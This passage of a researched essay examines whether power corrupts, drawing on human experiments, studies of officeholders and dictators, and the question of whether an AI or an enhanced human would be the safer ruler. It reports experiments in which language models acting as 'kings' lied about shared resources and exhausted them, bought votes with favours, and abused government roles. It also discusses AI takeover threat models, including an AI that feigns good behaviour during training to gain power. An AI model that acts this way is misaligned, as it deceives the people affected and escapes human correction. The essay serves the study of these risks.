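These results conflict with the Swiss one, but less than they seem to. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and showing that a trait doesn't change the effect of power takes a large sample. The prizes also differed, and a student who wouldn't compromise her self-respect for a slightly better chance of $100 might do so for more money.

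Testosterone may matter too. In the Swiss experiment, power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suspected that power affects such people by making them more narcissistic, and in particular more entitled. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told 206 people that they had the best leadership score in their group, but made only half of them the boss. Narcissism rose with power among people who had high testosterone to begin with. This suggests why power might corrupt men more often than women, but the researchers measured testosterone and did not change it, so something correlated with it could be responsible.

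The effect of power also depends on the job. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) assigned people powerful or powerless roles in an email exchange, and the powerful ones were better at telling the others apart as individuals. That advantage could disappear when their task focused them on the organisation instead of the people in it. Bosses may therefore overlook their subordinates more because of their task than because of their power. A head of state responsible for millions of people would have the same problem on a very large scale.

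People with power can also treat others worse when they aren't respected. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky thought that people with power but little respect would take out their resentment on others, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows*. In their experiment, students chose tasks for a partner to perform. Gizmodo's *A little power corrupts way more than absolute control* reports that students given the lowly title "Worker" were much more likely than "Idea Producers" to make the partner bark like a dog. This may explain why some prison guards and petty officials mistreat people, but it should make us less worried about a ruler whom everybody admires.

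### Which findings have survived

Much of this research never gave anyone power. In a well-known experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, described in Scientific American, 66 people wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then worked with a fan blowing in their faces. About two-thirds of those who had written about having power moved the fan, compared with fewer than a third of the others. Moving a fan harms nobody, so this would be evidence of lost inhibition, not corruption. The experiment also had no neutral group, so remembering powerlessness may have made people timid while remembering power had no effect.

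Psychologists call this technique priming, and it has a poor replication record. When independent teams repeated 52 experiments on various kinds of social priming, none found a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was near zero. When one of the original researchers took part, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, also criticise priming because people may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. They note, too, that the effects of power are not always bad.

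Attempts to repeat experiments on power have mostly failed. Galinsky had reported that people who felt powerful were worse at seeing things from someone else's position, but Many Labs 3, which repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 universities, did not find this. Woltin, Corneille and colleagues (2010) had linked feelings of power with concern for others, but a 2025 repeat with 265 people found no significant difference between those who felt powerful and those who felt powerless (recorded in FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*). FORRT, which tracks such attempts, also lists a failed repeat of *From Power to Inaction*, a study of how power affects people who feel ambivalent.

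Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel ran an experiment that distinguished between power over others and freedom from their influence. Another team repeated it with 295 people instead of 113 in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*. They did not find that either kind of power made people bolder, and the effects on stereotyping only partly matched the original ones and were much smaller.

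Stapel invented data in dozens of papers, which casts doubt on some of the field. He co-wrote an influential study of hypocrisy, in which people primed with power condemned other people's cheating more strongly and cheated more themselves. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes Lammers as saying that an official committee cleared all his work on power with Stapel. The hypocrisy study's data may therefore be real, but most of the study still relied on the same kind of priming.

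Replication failures are common throughout social science. Replication Index cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of originally significant claims held up. A reasonable starting estimate for each of these experiments is therefore roughly even odds, lowered for small samples and priming. By that standard, the claims that feeling powerful makes people less compassionate or less able to take others' perspectives are now doubtful. So is DeCelles's experiment with students, although her survey of workers did not use priming.

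The Swiss experiments deserve more trust. They used real money and fairly large groups, they gave some people more actual control than others, and the main result appeared in both. But both come from one team and one business school, and business students may not be typical. In a study that MacLellan cites, MBA students scored higher than managers on a test of how manipulative people are. Kipnis's supervisors and Gwinn's students also had a kind of power, and both groups came to think less of the people under them, but those studies need to be repeated with larger groups.

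An LSE blog post describes a field experiment that followed 108 managers for ten working days. On half of those days, the researchers gave the managers an exercise meant to make them feel powerful. According to the post, the results were largely in line with Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. The managers were dealing with real colleagues, which is a great improvement on a laboratory study. But their authority was the same every day, so the experiment tested the effects of feeling powerful more than those of holding power.

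### Who goes looking for power

The political scientist Brian Klaas makes the case for selection in *Corruptible* (2021), for which he interviewed more than 500 people, many of them in positions of power. He accepts that power changes people but thinks we exaggerate how much. Powerful people often have to choose between bad options, so even a decent leader will do harm. They also get better at misbehaving with practice, have more opportunities to do it, and are watched more closely. Any of these could make someone look newly corrupt even if their character had not changed.

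Klaas is more interested in who applies. The police department of Doraville, a small city in Georgia, once advertised itself with a video of officers in combat gear riding in an armoured vehicle. New Zealand's police recruited with a comic video in which officers chased a suspect and stopped to help people on the way. A young man who wanted to frighten people would find Doraville's video much more attractive. Klaas argues that better recruitment can therefore do more good than trying to reform the wrong people after hiring them.

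The results of the Stanford prison experiment of 1971 may reflect the kind of people who volunteered for it. Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 students to be guards or prisoners by coin toss, and stopped the experiment after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. For decades this was the standard proof that a bad situation corrupts ordinary people. The coin toss prevented selection between guards and prisoners, but not selection in who volunteered, and the students had all answered an advertisement for a study of prison life. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two advertisements that were identical except that one left out the words "of prison life". The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, narcissism and authoritarianism, and lower on empathy. Later research also showed that Zimbardo's team had coached the guards to be tough.

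The kind of people who seek government jobs depends on the country. In an experiment in Bangalore, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. When other researchers ran a similar test in Denmark, where the civil service is unusually honest, the students who wanted government jobs tended to be the honest ones. These results suggest that dishonest people seek positions where they can profit from dishonesty, rather than power as such.

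Selection can have a large effect even if each step favours the wrong people only slightly. Suppose 5% of those who enter politics are ruthless, and that reaching the top takes n promotions, at each of which a ruthless person is r times as likely to succeed as anyone else. Then

odds at the top = odds at the bottom × r^n.

The odds that someone at the bottom is ruthless are 1 to 19. After five promotions with r = 2, the odds are 32 to 19, so 63% of the people at the top are ruthless, although nobody has changed. If colleagues punish ruthlessness a little, so that r = 0.8, the share falls to under 2%.

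In ordinary organisations r may be close to 1. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities and, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. Selfish and aggressive people had risen no further than anyone else. Intimidating others gained them some power, but they lost about as much because people disliked working with them. Scientific American reports that Keltner's team found something similar in an American college sorority, whose members gossiped about domineering women and gave more influence to those who looked after the group.

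But this restraint works only where people need their colleagues' goodwill. The coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would need few human helpers, so a plotter would have little to lose by being disliked. Only people willing to deceive or imprison others could stage such coups, so anyone who took over a country with secretly loyal machines would have shown that willingness before he ruled it.

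### What office does to the people who win it

Close elections resemble an experiment. The loser wanted power about as much as the winner did, so later differences between them are likely to come from holding office. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig made this comparison in India, where candidates must declare their wealth. Among people who ran in two consecutive state elections, the winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of the runners-up. Some of the extra wealth may have been acquired honestly, but a state legislator's salary was too small to account for much of it.

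This supports Acton's view that power corrupts, and suggests that the corruption isn't explained entirely by corrupt people being more likely to gain power. But defeated candidates have no public contracts to sell, so this evidence, like the Swiss experiments, can't show whether power weakens people's consciences or just gives them more opportunity to act corruptly.

The prospect of losing office clearly affects how much politicians steal. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied reports from government audits of randomly chosen towns in Brazil. Mayors who could run for re-election stole 27% less than mayors in their last permitted term, who have the same power over the town as before but can no longer be voted out.

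Short terms are therefore not a simple solution, because somebody who cannot be re-elected has less reason to behave well. But long terms are also risky. One of the few pieces of evidence about what happens when people stay in power longer comes from Italy, where researchers compared mayors who had narrowly won another term with those who had narrowly lost. More time in office led to worse public contracts, with fewer companies competing for them. The researchers suspected that mayors and local firms had gradually learned to collude.

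Diplomats in New York are a purer case of impunity. Until 2002 they did not have to pay parking fines, and in five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. Diplomats from very corrupt countries had the most, and those from Norway and Sweden had none. Immunity therefore revealed habits they had brought from home. Violations fell by about 98% after the city began taking away offenders' special number plates, so enforcement could curb the abuse without improving anyone's character.

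### From a business school to a whole country

No experiment can give a student lasting power over millions of people, so any conclusion about near-total power extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Some features of the laboratory probably make power look safer than it is. The experiments last about an hour, the sums are small, and a researcher is in charge. Participants don't spend years among flatterers or learn to think of opponents as traitors. Nearly all the research also concerns how powerful people treat those beneath them. Psychologists know little about how they treat powerful rivals, whom a would-be ruler has most reason to fear.

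Other features of the experiments exaggerate the danger. Taking more than your share in an experimenter's game is very different from robbing someone, because the rules allow it. The leaders in the Swiss experiment could also gain only by making their followers poorer. A ruler who owned an enormous machine economy could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny fraction of his income, so greed alone might do less harm than it does in a poor country. But that wealth would offer little protection against a ruler like Stalin, whose worst crimes had more to do with fear and ideology than with money.

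King Leopold II of Belgium is closer to the case that matters, and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used him to make this point. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch who needed his parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave far more men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally ruled the Congo, where nobody could vote him out or refuse him money. His agents there took hostages and killed or mutilated people to make villages collect rubber, and probably millions died.

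Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, so a gradual change in his character cannot explain why he treated their people so differently. Nor can the tendency of ruthless people to seek power fully explain it, because he inherited his throne, although he did scheme for years to get a colony. Racism surely made it easier for him to ignore the Congolese, as Hume would have predicted. But the most important difference seems to be that Belgians could stop him and the Congolese could not. His case suggests that near-total power can be disastrous in the hands of someone who would have been a tolerable constitutional king.

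Many dictators need terror to stay in power, though Leopold did not. Saddam Hussein punished whole communities for rebellion, and a gentler ruler might soon have lost power to a harsher one. If dictators are cruel mainly for this reason, a ruler with perfectly loyal machines might be less cruel than Saddam, because he would not need to bribe generals or frighten crowds. But he could also ignore elections, auditors and fines, which did more than good character to restrain the mayors and the diplomats.

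## Whether an enhanced human would be a safer ruler than a machine

Writers have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether an enhanced human or a machine would be the safer ruler. A machine that nobody can bribe or flatter might be safer, since unchecked power is so dangerous in human hands. But people have a fair idea of what other people want, whereas a machine's goals could turn out to be almost anything.

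### The case for starting with a human mind

In a 2011 message to a transhumanist mailing list, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, said that most of his field's conclusions so far suggested humanity would be more likely to survive a transition driven by uploaded human minds than one driven by designed AI.

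His reason was that a safe AI is hard to design. Its designers must work out which motives would be safe, even in situations nobody has thought of, and then build those motives in without mistakes, although programmers often make mistakes and work under competitive pressure. Human motives are messy and unreliable, but they are familiar, and an upload would have them from the start. A civilisation of uploads would therefore still care about some of the things people care about now.

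Sandberg also expected uploads to improve slowly, because a brain is too tangled to redesign easily. One upload would probably not get so far ahead that it could ignore the others, so police and markets could still restrain it. He wrote that people have long experience of building "complex societies out of unfriendly humans". An AI that rapidly rewrote its own software might have no equals to restrain it.

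This argument is mainly that uploads would not produce a single ruler, and it gives much less reason to trust an upload who did become one. Sandberg made an exception for superorganisms of copies like those Shulman describes. He also thought that AI, like uploads, would probably develop gradually, which would leave time to notice and correct bad motives. If so, uploads lose much of their advantage over AI.

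Sandberg was replying to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had reached the opposite conclusion. Loosemore thought designers could potentially control an AI's motives, but nobody could control those of an unmodified upload. Hibbard trusted engineers for much the same reason.

A reader of a later essay on uploading suggested that researchers who could read and change every part of a copied brain might make it safer than an unfamiliar AI, though the reader called the idea dystopian. Editing the brain would also shift power from the upload to its editors. And the more they changed, the less they could rely on knowing how human minds behave, and that knowledge was the reason for starting with a human mind.

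### What an enhanced human would bring along

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that he had hoped to find clearly safer routes to superhuman intelligence in "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to extend human minds, but was disappointed. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans treat competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, although losers today can often copy the winners or go to work for them, so a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

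In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) returned to this danger and illustrated it with a joke from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge suggested encouraging public research, since nobody can ban secret military work, and letting as many people as possible benefit. These measures would enlarge the elite but wouldn't make its members more benevolent.

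People evolved sympathy as well as aggression, so a designer who builds an AI from scratch has to add sympathy and not just leave out aggression. An AI with no aggression could still remove people who were in its way, much as a builder clears trees.

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), argues that uploads are not "aligned", meaning that they can't be relied on to want what is good for everyone else. Humans can't either, so they invented protections such as locks and police. A fully aligned mind would want nothing for itself and would care about its own survival only so that it could keep helping. Even devoted parents fall short of that. Most people have some conscience, but the law also restrains them, which is possible because their abilities are ordinary.

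An uploaded human mind that copied and upgraded itself could escape the law. Dearnaley imagines someone who raises their IQ to 1,000, then finds that a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. He doubts that a virtual palace with virtual servants would satisfy such a person, because dictators also want real people to obey and admire them, and have usually made too many enemies to retire safely. He would put enhanced uploads under a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as clever as any of them. Engineers would therefore have to learn to align AI before anyone enhanced an upload, and Dearnaley considers uploading people before then more dangerous than AI.

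He and Sandberg agree that people behave tolerably when others can restrain them, but disagree about whether uploads would improve quickly enough to escape that restraint. Dearnaley is right that a mind isn't safe just because it is human. But he compares real humans with an AI that has "the morals of an angel", which nobody yet knows how to build. Someone afraid of an uploaded Stalin should also consider what a badly aligned AI would do with the same power.

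If Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of corruption is right, designed minds have a further advantage. He wrote that an AI whose designers had succeeded in making it benevolent would no more be corrupted by power than it would start to bleed red blood, because the tendency depends on specific circuits that human genes build. However, today's language models learn from human writing, much of it by or about powerful people, and they might pick up human habits from it. Even an AI without those habits could exploit people if doing so helped it reach some other goal.

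### Language models with power over others

Since late 2025, several experiments have put language models in charge of other players. The simplest uses the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Human players give away about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the dictator's role. Most usually split the money evenly, and several often gave away more than half. Qwen tended more than the others to favour itself.

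The models had nothing to spend the money on, so they lost nothing by giving it away. Some were also erratic, so it would be unwise to trust them as rulers. Gemini, for example, gave away far more when the prompt used the abbreviation "BTC" than when it used the full name, "Bitcoin".

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) used a longer game in which four copies of one model share a pool of $120. Each takes some money in every round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. The group can therefore take $60 a round for all twelve rounds. In the equal version, the players choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" chooses last and can take everything left. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of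 the pool, and can lie about it.

Unequal power made the pool much less likely to last. Across eleven models, it lasted all twelve rounds 35% less often with a boss than among equals, 73% less often with a king, and 87% less often with a king who could lie. Among the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these models usually gave a figure that was too low, which encouraged the others to take less.

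The models took very different amounts, though. In an earlier experiment with people, kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of Borah's game, GPT-4o took $17.40 and o3 took $12.60, but Llama 3.3 took $60 and GPT-4o mini took $72.60. The people played only once, whereas the models had eleven more rounds to play and so had more reason to hold back, which makes the two high figures look even worse.

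Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two of the models, and they behaved almost exactly as before, so they were not just acting out the word "king". Ignorance doesn't explain the result either, because GPT-4o mini calculated a sustainable share correctly every time in a separate test, yet as king it usually destroyed the pool in the first round.

Like the Swiss experiments with human leaders, these results are still ambiguous, because a king has more to take as well as more power. Borah also had people judge whether the models' written reasoning showed concern for others. GPT-5's did in 80% of samples when it was a boss, 25% when it was a king and none when it was a king who could lie. But when it was a subordinate, the share also fell, from 90% to 35% and then 31%, apparently because cooperating with an unrestrained king seemed pointless. The rules seem to have made all the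 players more selfish, including those without power.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which elections did little to help. Five AI players decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and every five rounds they elected a manager who could reward or punish them. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes. When it carried a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, and only GPT-4o did not. Groups made up of a single model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 because the challengers split the vote.

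A selfish player could still manage a group well. Grok contributed in only 16% of rounds when there was no manager, yet the groups it managed did nearly as well as the groups Claude managed, which did best. The prompt told every model to earn as much as possible, so a model that bargained for a paid job was following its instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to incentives than of whether they would seek power without them.

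*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) assigned AI models to government bodies such as a treasury and a parliament, and used another model to check the transcripts for corruption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed a clear abuse in 60% of runs under a simplified American federal system, in 10% under a "communist" one and in none under a "socialist" one. GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist system, at 75%, and one small Qwen model was corrupt in every run under all three. The paper concludes that institutions usually matter more than the choice of model, which fits the results for Claude and GPT-5 mini but not for the Qwen model. Every model in the simulation held some authority, so the results can't show whether power made any of them worse.

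There is more direct evidence that models pick up human habits tied to rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. In the senior role, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 used "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders tend to. Models in senior roles were also slightly more persuasive. GPT-5 persuaded its partner in 18.2% of conversations as the senior speaker and 15.7% as the junior one. These habits are fairly harmless, but the models learned them without human genes, so they might learn worse ones in the same way.

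The experiments show that many models abuse unchecked power in games, but not that power corrupts them. Playing a game doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that rules greedily as king may be doing what it would always have done in that position. Most of the models tested are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

### The average human and the average AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, asks which kind of takeover would leave the world worse off. He describes the essay as a rough research note. He first compares a randomly chosen person with a typical future AI system, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better.

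Davidson bases this on how humans and AI systems learn. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI developers try to reward only helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than parents can watch a child. He finds today's systems kinder and more patient than most people.

Davidson admits that future training may do less to encourage kindness. Developers are running out of internet text, so systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming and research, which reward success. A system trained this way might care about finishing on time and never wasting resources. If it ruled the world, it might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone. He still expects some kindness to survive, especially in systems trained for work such as counselling.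 He suggests that a programming system could learn in a simulated company, where it had colleagues and customers to treat well.

In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader said that today's systems are only acting nice, as their developers told them to, and that other prompts can make them act badly. Another replied that if a system plays a role in every situation that matters, the role is its character. That is sensible for situations the system has already met, but no AI has yet ruled anything, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ruling. A clever AI with bad goals would also behave well during training, because that would help it reach a position of power.

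One possible advantage of an AI ruler is that its developers can stop it from changing. A commenter imagined appointing a version of Claude as guardian of the world for a fixed term, and another pointed out that a frozen mind could not be gradually corrupted by office, as human rulers tend to be. Freezing an AI would not correct any fault it started with, however, and a ruler that could not learn might govern a changing world badly.

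### The kind of human or AI that would take over

Davidson separately compares the humans and the AI systems that would actually take over, since an average person wouldn't and an average AI might not. Both groups would probably be worse than average, but the AI group could be much worse, because nobody knows how widely the values of future AI systems will vary.

A simple model shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose the least restrained 16% of each group would take over if they could. If restraint and good values both follow normal distributions, then

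average values of those who take over ≈ μ − 1.5ρσ,

where μ is the average goodness of the whole group's values, σ is their spread, and ρ is how closely restraint and good values go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With invented numbers, the results are:

| Group | μ | σ | ρ | Those who take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2.0 |
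| Humans | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, the average AI is better than the average human, but the AI systems that take over are worse than the humans who do. In the last two rows, the AI systems that take over are better than their human counterparts.

Davidson suspects that ρ is fairly low for AI. Whether a system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human correction, and developers might fail to teach it this but still make it care about people. Such a system might take over because it was sure it could do more good in charge. He expects human would-be dictators to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is much less likely in an AI. He allows that a dictator with boundless wealth would have fewer practical reasons to hurt anyone, and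 that a human who followed AI advice would make fewer disastrous mistakes. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

The commenter evhub replied that this is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and also more likely to have terrible values when it does. In the model, a takeover would be evidence that μ for AI had been much lower than anyone thought. This seems to be the best objection to Davidson's conclusion. An AI takeover should shake people's confidence in their training methods, especially if that confidence was high.

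Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. One commenter mentioned a system meant to identify tumours in medical images that learned to identify rulers instead. Davidson expects AI systems to form recognisable human concepts, but, as another reader remarked, a system can form such concepts and still pursue the wrong one.

The clearest reason to prefer a human ruler is the risk of human extinction. An AI with strange goals might have no use for people, whereas most human ambitions involve other humans, even if only to dominate them. One participant doubted that this would protect many people. Past conquerors needed followers, but a future Hitler could replace nearly everyone with machines that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. This may overestimate how many rulers would want only artificial company. But if a ruler kept even a few million people alive, their descendants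 might one day recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

A person who thinks most human dictators would be indifferent to their subjects should probably fear an AI more, because indifferent humans still tend to leave people alive. Someone who thinks many dictators would be sadists with unlimited means could reasonably prefer the AI, since some people would rather die than live under a ruler who tortured them. The experiments with language models provide almost no evidence about this choice, because none of them tested what a model would do with people it no longer needed.

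It may also be hard to reduce one danger without increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls this an alignment tradeoff. Making AI systems more obedient makes them less likely to take over, but more useful to a person who wants to. One of Davidson's readers said that better alignment would matter most in cases where it only just fails or only just succeeds. If it only just fails, the AI in charge would probably have kept some human values, so it would be less frightening than an AI picked at random.

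The two kinds of takeover also overlap, because any human who took over would rely on AI for advice and force. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how willing 24 models were to help with requests that would shift power. The models usually helped, refusing 24% of requests to take power from somebody else and 41% when a whole society would lose power. They were more likely to refuse if the user claimed to be an AI agent, which suggests they would more readily help a human gain power than another AI. However, giving advice is far from carrying out a coup, and the requests described no illegal methods.

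Several commenters thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because human rulers change their minds and eventually die. Others replied that a ruler with superintelligent machines would ask them for protection from assassins and for a much longer life.

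## Whether an imbalance could be made permanent, and how it might be prevented

A dictator's death often leaves his system in place. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. Still, some deaths were soon followed by major changes. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections less than two years later.

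Dictators who lose power while alive usually lose it to insiders, such as generals and ministers. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. Popular uprisings removed about a tenth and foreign intervention about a twentieth.

Those figures understate the importance of workers and foreigners, because they often give the insiders a reason to act. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off the Shah's main income, and within months his army had stopped defending his government. In Romania in 1989, soldiers first fired on crowds and then joined them. These checks depend on one another. A strike achieves little if soldiers will force the strikers back to work, and soldiers are more likely to desert a ruler who can't pay them.

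### How each check could fail

An uploaded ruler would not age, and advanced AI might produce medicines that let a biological one live far longer. This would not necessarily make the ruler safer. Ambitious ministers can wait if they expect him to die within ten years, but if they expect him to rule for centuries, they have to plot against him or give up their ambitions. A very long life would therefore protect a ruler only if he could also govern without ambitious ministers.

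A ruler might make his power permanent by using machines to replace the soldiers and officials who could desert him. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that better surveillance and lie detection could also help him find plotters early. These changes would remove the check from insiders, which by Svolik's count has ended more dictatorships than all others combined.

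In *Temptation*, Hibbard argued that good intentions are not enough to make robot soldiers safe. Military planners judge a foreign threat by what a country could do as well as by what it intends, and he wanted people to judge their own government's robots the same way. This seems right, because a robot army will probably outlast the government that bought it.

Outside rivals would remain a check as long as no country or company gained a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. Such an advantage could lead to what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictator, a machine, or even a democratic world government if it could prevent any challenge to its supremacy.

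The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, its people were tired of war, and its leaders disagreed about what to do. Bostrom thinks an AI with a similar lead might be more willing to use it, since it would have no colleagues to persuade. A human ruler with an army of loyal machines would also have fewer colleagues to persuade than President Truman had.

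A company or country that was briefly ahead might gain a lasting advantage without fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how it could buy up land and minerals before others saw their value, build huge solar farms on the high seas, file patents on an enormous scale, or influence regulations in its favour. The paper's historical example is Russia, which had better weapons than many of its neighbours and increased its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia's government has collapsed twice since then, but the country still has most of the land.

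A small lead could also grow without the leader doing anything special. When growth is exponential, a follower who is always one year behind always has the same fraction of the leader's output. But if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the fraction shrinks. Suppose everyone's output follows the same path, and the leader's output after t years is proportional to 1/(10 − t). A follower one year behind has 1/(11 − t), so

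leader's output ÷ follower's output = (11 − t)/(10 − t).

The leader is 10% ahead at the start, twice as far along after nine years, and 11 times as far along after 9.9 years. No real economy could follow this path to the end, because output would become infinite in the tenth year, but the leader would need to follow only a short stretch of it.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Hibbard imagined one mind dominating our region of the universe for millions or billions of years, which is a much stronger claim than that somebody might take over. If a regime has the same chance p of falling every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, p would have to be about 0.07%. For even odds of lasting a million years, p would have to be below one in a million, and no human institution has lasted anywhere near that long.

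The calculation changes if the regime becomes more secure over time. Suppose its chance of falling is 5% in the first decade and halves each decade after that. Its chance of ever falling is then only about 10%. Whether a regime could last indefinitely therefore depends on whether the dangers to its ruler would shrink towards zero or some would persist.

Rivalry among allies would probably persist for a while. If a president and the head of an AI company seized power together, each would be the greatest remaining threat to the other. However, this rivalry might not help anyone else, because quarrels within a ruling group can make it smaller instead of bringing it down. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided the Roman world among themselves after Caesar's murder, and within about twelve years Octavian had pushed out the other two and ruled alone.

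A ruler who trusted nobody could govern through copies of himself or of one loyal AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this could preserve a regime very well. Religions and political institutions sometimes survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and AI might let a ruler copy a whole regime in the same way. But Christians have copied nearly the same text for well over a thousand years and have still fought wars over what it means. Copies of an AI official could likewise start with identical values and disagree about how to apply them to a new situation. As with Shulman's superorganisms, a ruler could prevent this by resetting the copies, but would lose what the copies had learned.

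New inventions have also helped bring down long-standing rulers. From the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan kept most foreigners out and faced no serious military challenge for two centuries. American steamships with modern guns arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later. Those ships came from outside Japan, but a world government would have no outside rivals, and it could forbid dangerous research at home. New inventions would therefore be a much weaker check on a singleton than on an ordinary dictatorship.

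Settling space might make an imbalance permanent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, star systems seem to be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. But the same advantage would protect a colony that broke away. An order to a settlement a hundred light years away would take a century to arrive, and the ruler would wait another century to learn whether anyone had obeyed. It is hard to see how the ruler could keep control of the settlers unless their values stayed fixed. Ease of defence would therefore help the first division of space last, but it would not keep all of space under one ruler.

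These arguments make literal permanence doubtful, but none of them gives much reason to expect such a regime to end within a human lifetime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly uses the weaker phrase "hard to reverse", which the evidence supports better.

### Bargains that have to come early

Preventing such a takeover should be much easier than reversing one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against leaving the problem to future AI systems, even though they will be better at solving problems, because people who had already seized power would control those systems and would have no reason to ask them to restore the balance.

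It also argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. If the value of power rises with the square root of one's share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. A leader who cared only about being supreme would refuse, and so would one who was already confident of winning, which is why such a deal becomes harder to make as the race goes on.

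The winner would also have to keep the promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the two countries could build the treaty into their automated armies, in a way each could verify, so that the machines would refuse to break it. Nobody knows how to do this reliably yet. If the method worked too well, it could hold both countries to a bad treaty long after they wanted to change it.

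Other measures need less trust. Governments could make sure that several democracies have data centres and chip factories, and that many people and firms have access to the best AI. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, including legal ones. All this takes time, and officials serve terms of several years and treaties take years to negotiate. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The same tenfold speed-up would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis from 13 days to 31 hours.

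If there is no agreement, rivals may use sabotage. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes a paper by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and two co-authors. They argued that no country could build superintelligence alone, because its rivals would use cyberattacks or other sabotage to disable the project before it was finished. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Experts at the research organisation RAND replied that cloud computing leaves no single site to attack, and that countries had trouble judging their rivals' progress even on nuclear weapons, which are harder to hide than software. The doctrine also would not protect people from their own government.

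### Hibbard's price for greater intelligence

In a 2008 article, Hibbard proposed a new social contract that would allow minds to be unequal. Any mind could have much more than normal human intelligence if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The rule would apply to enhanced humans and uploads as well as to AI.

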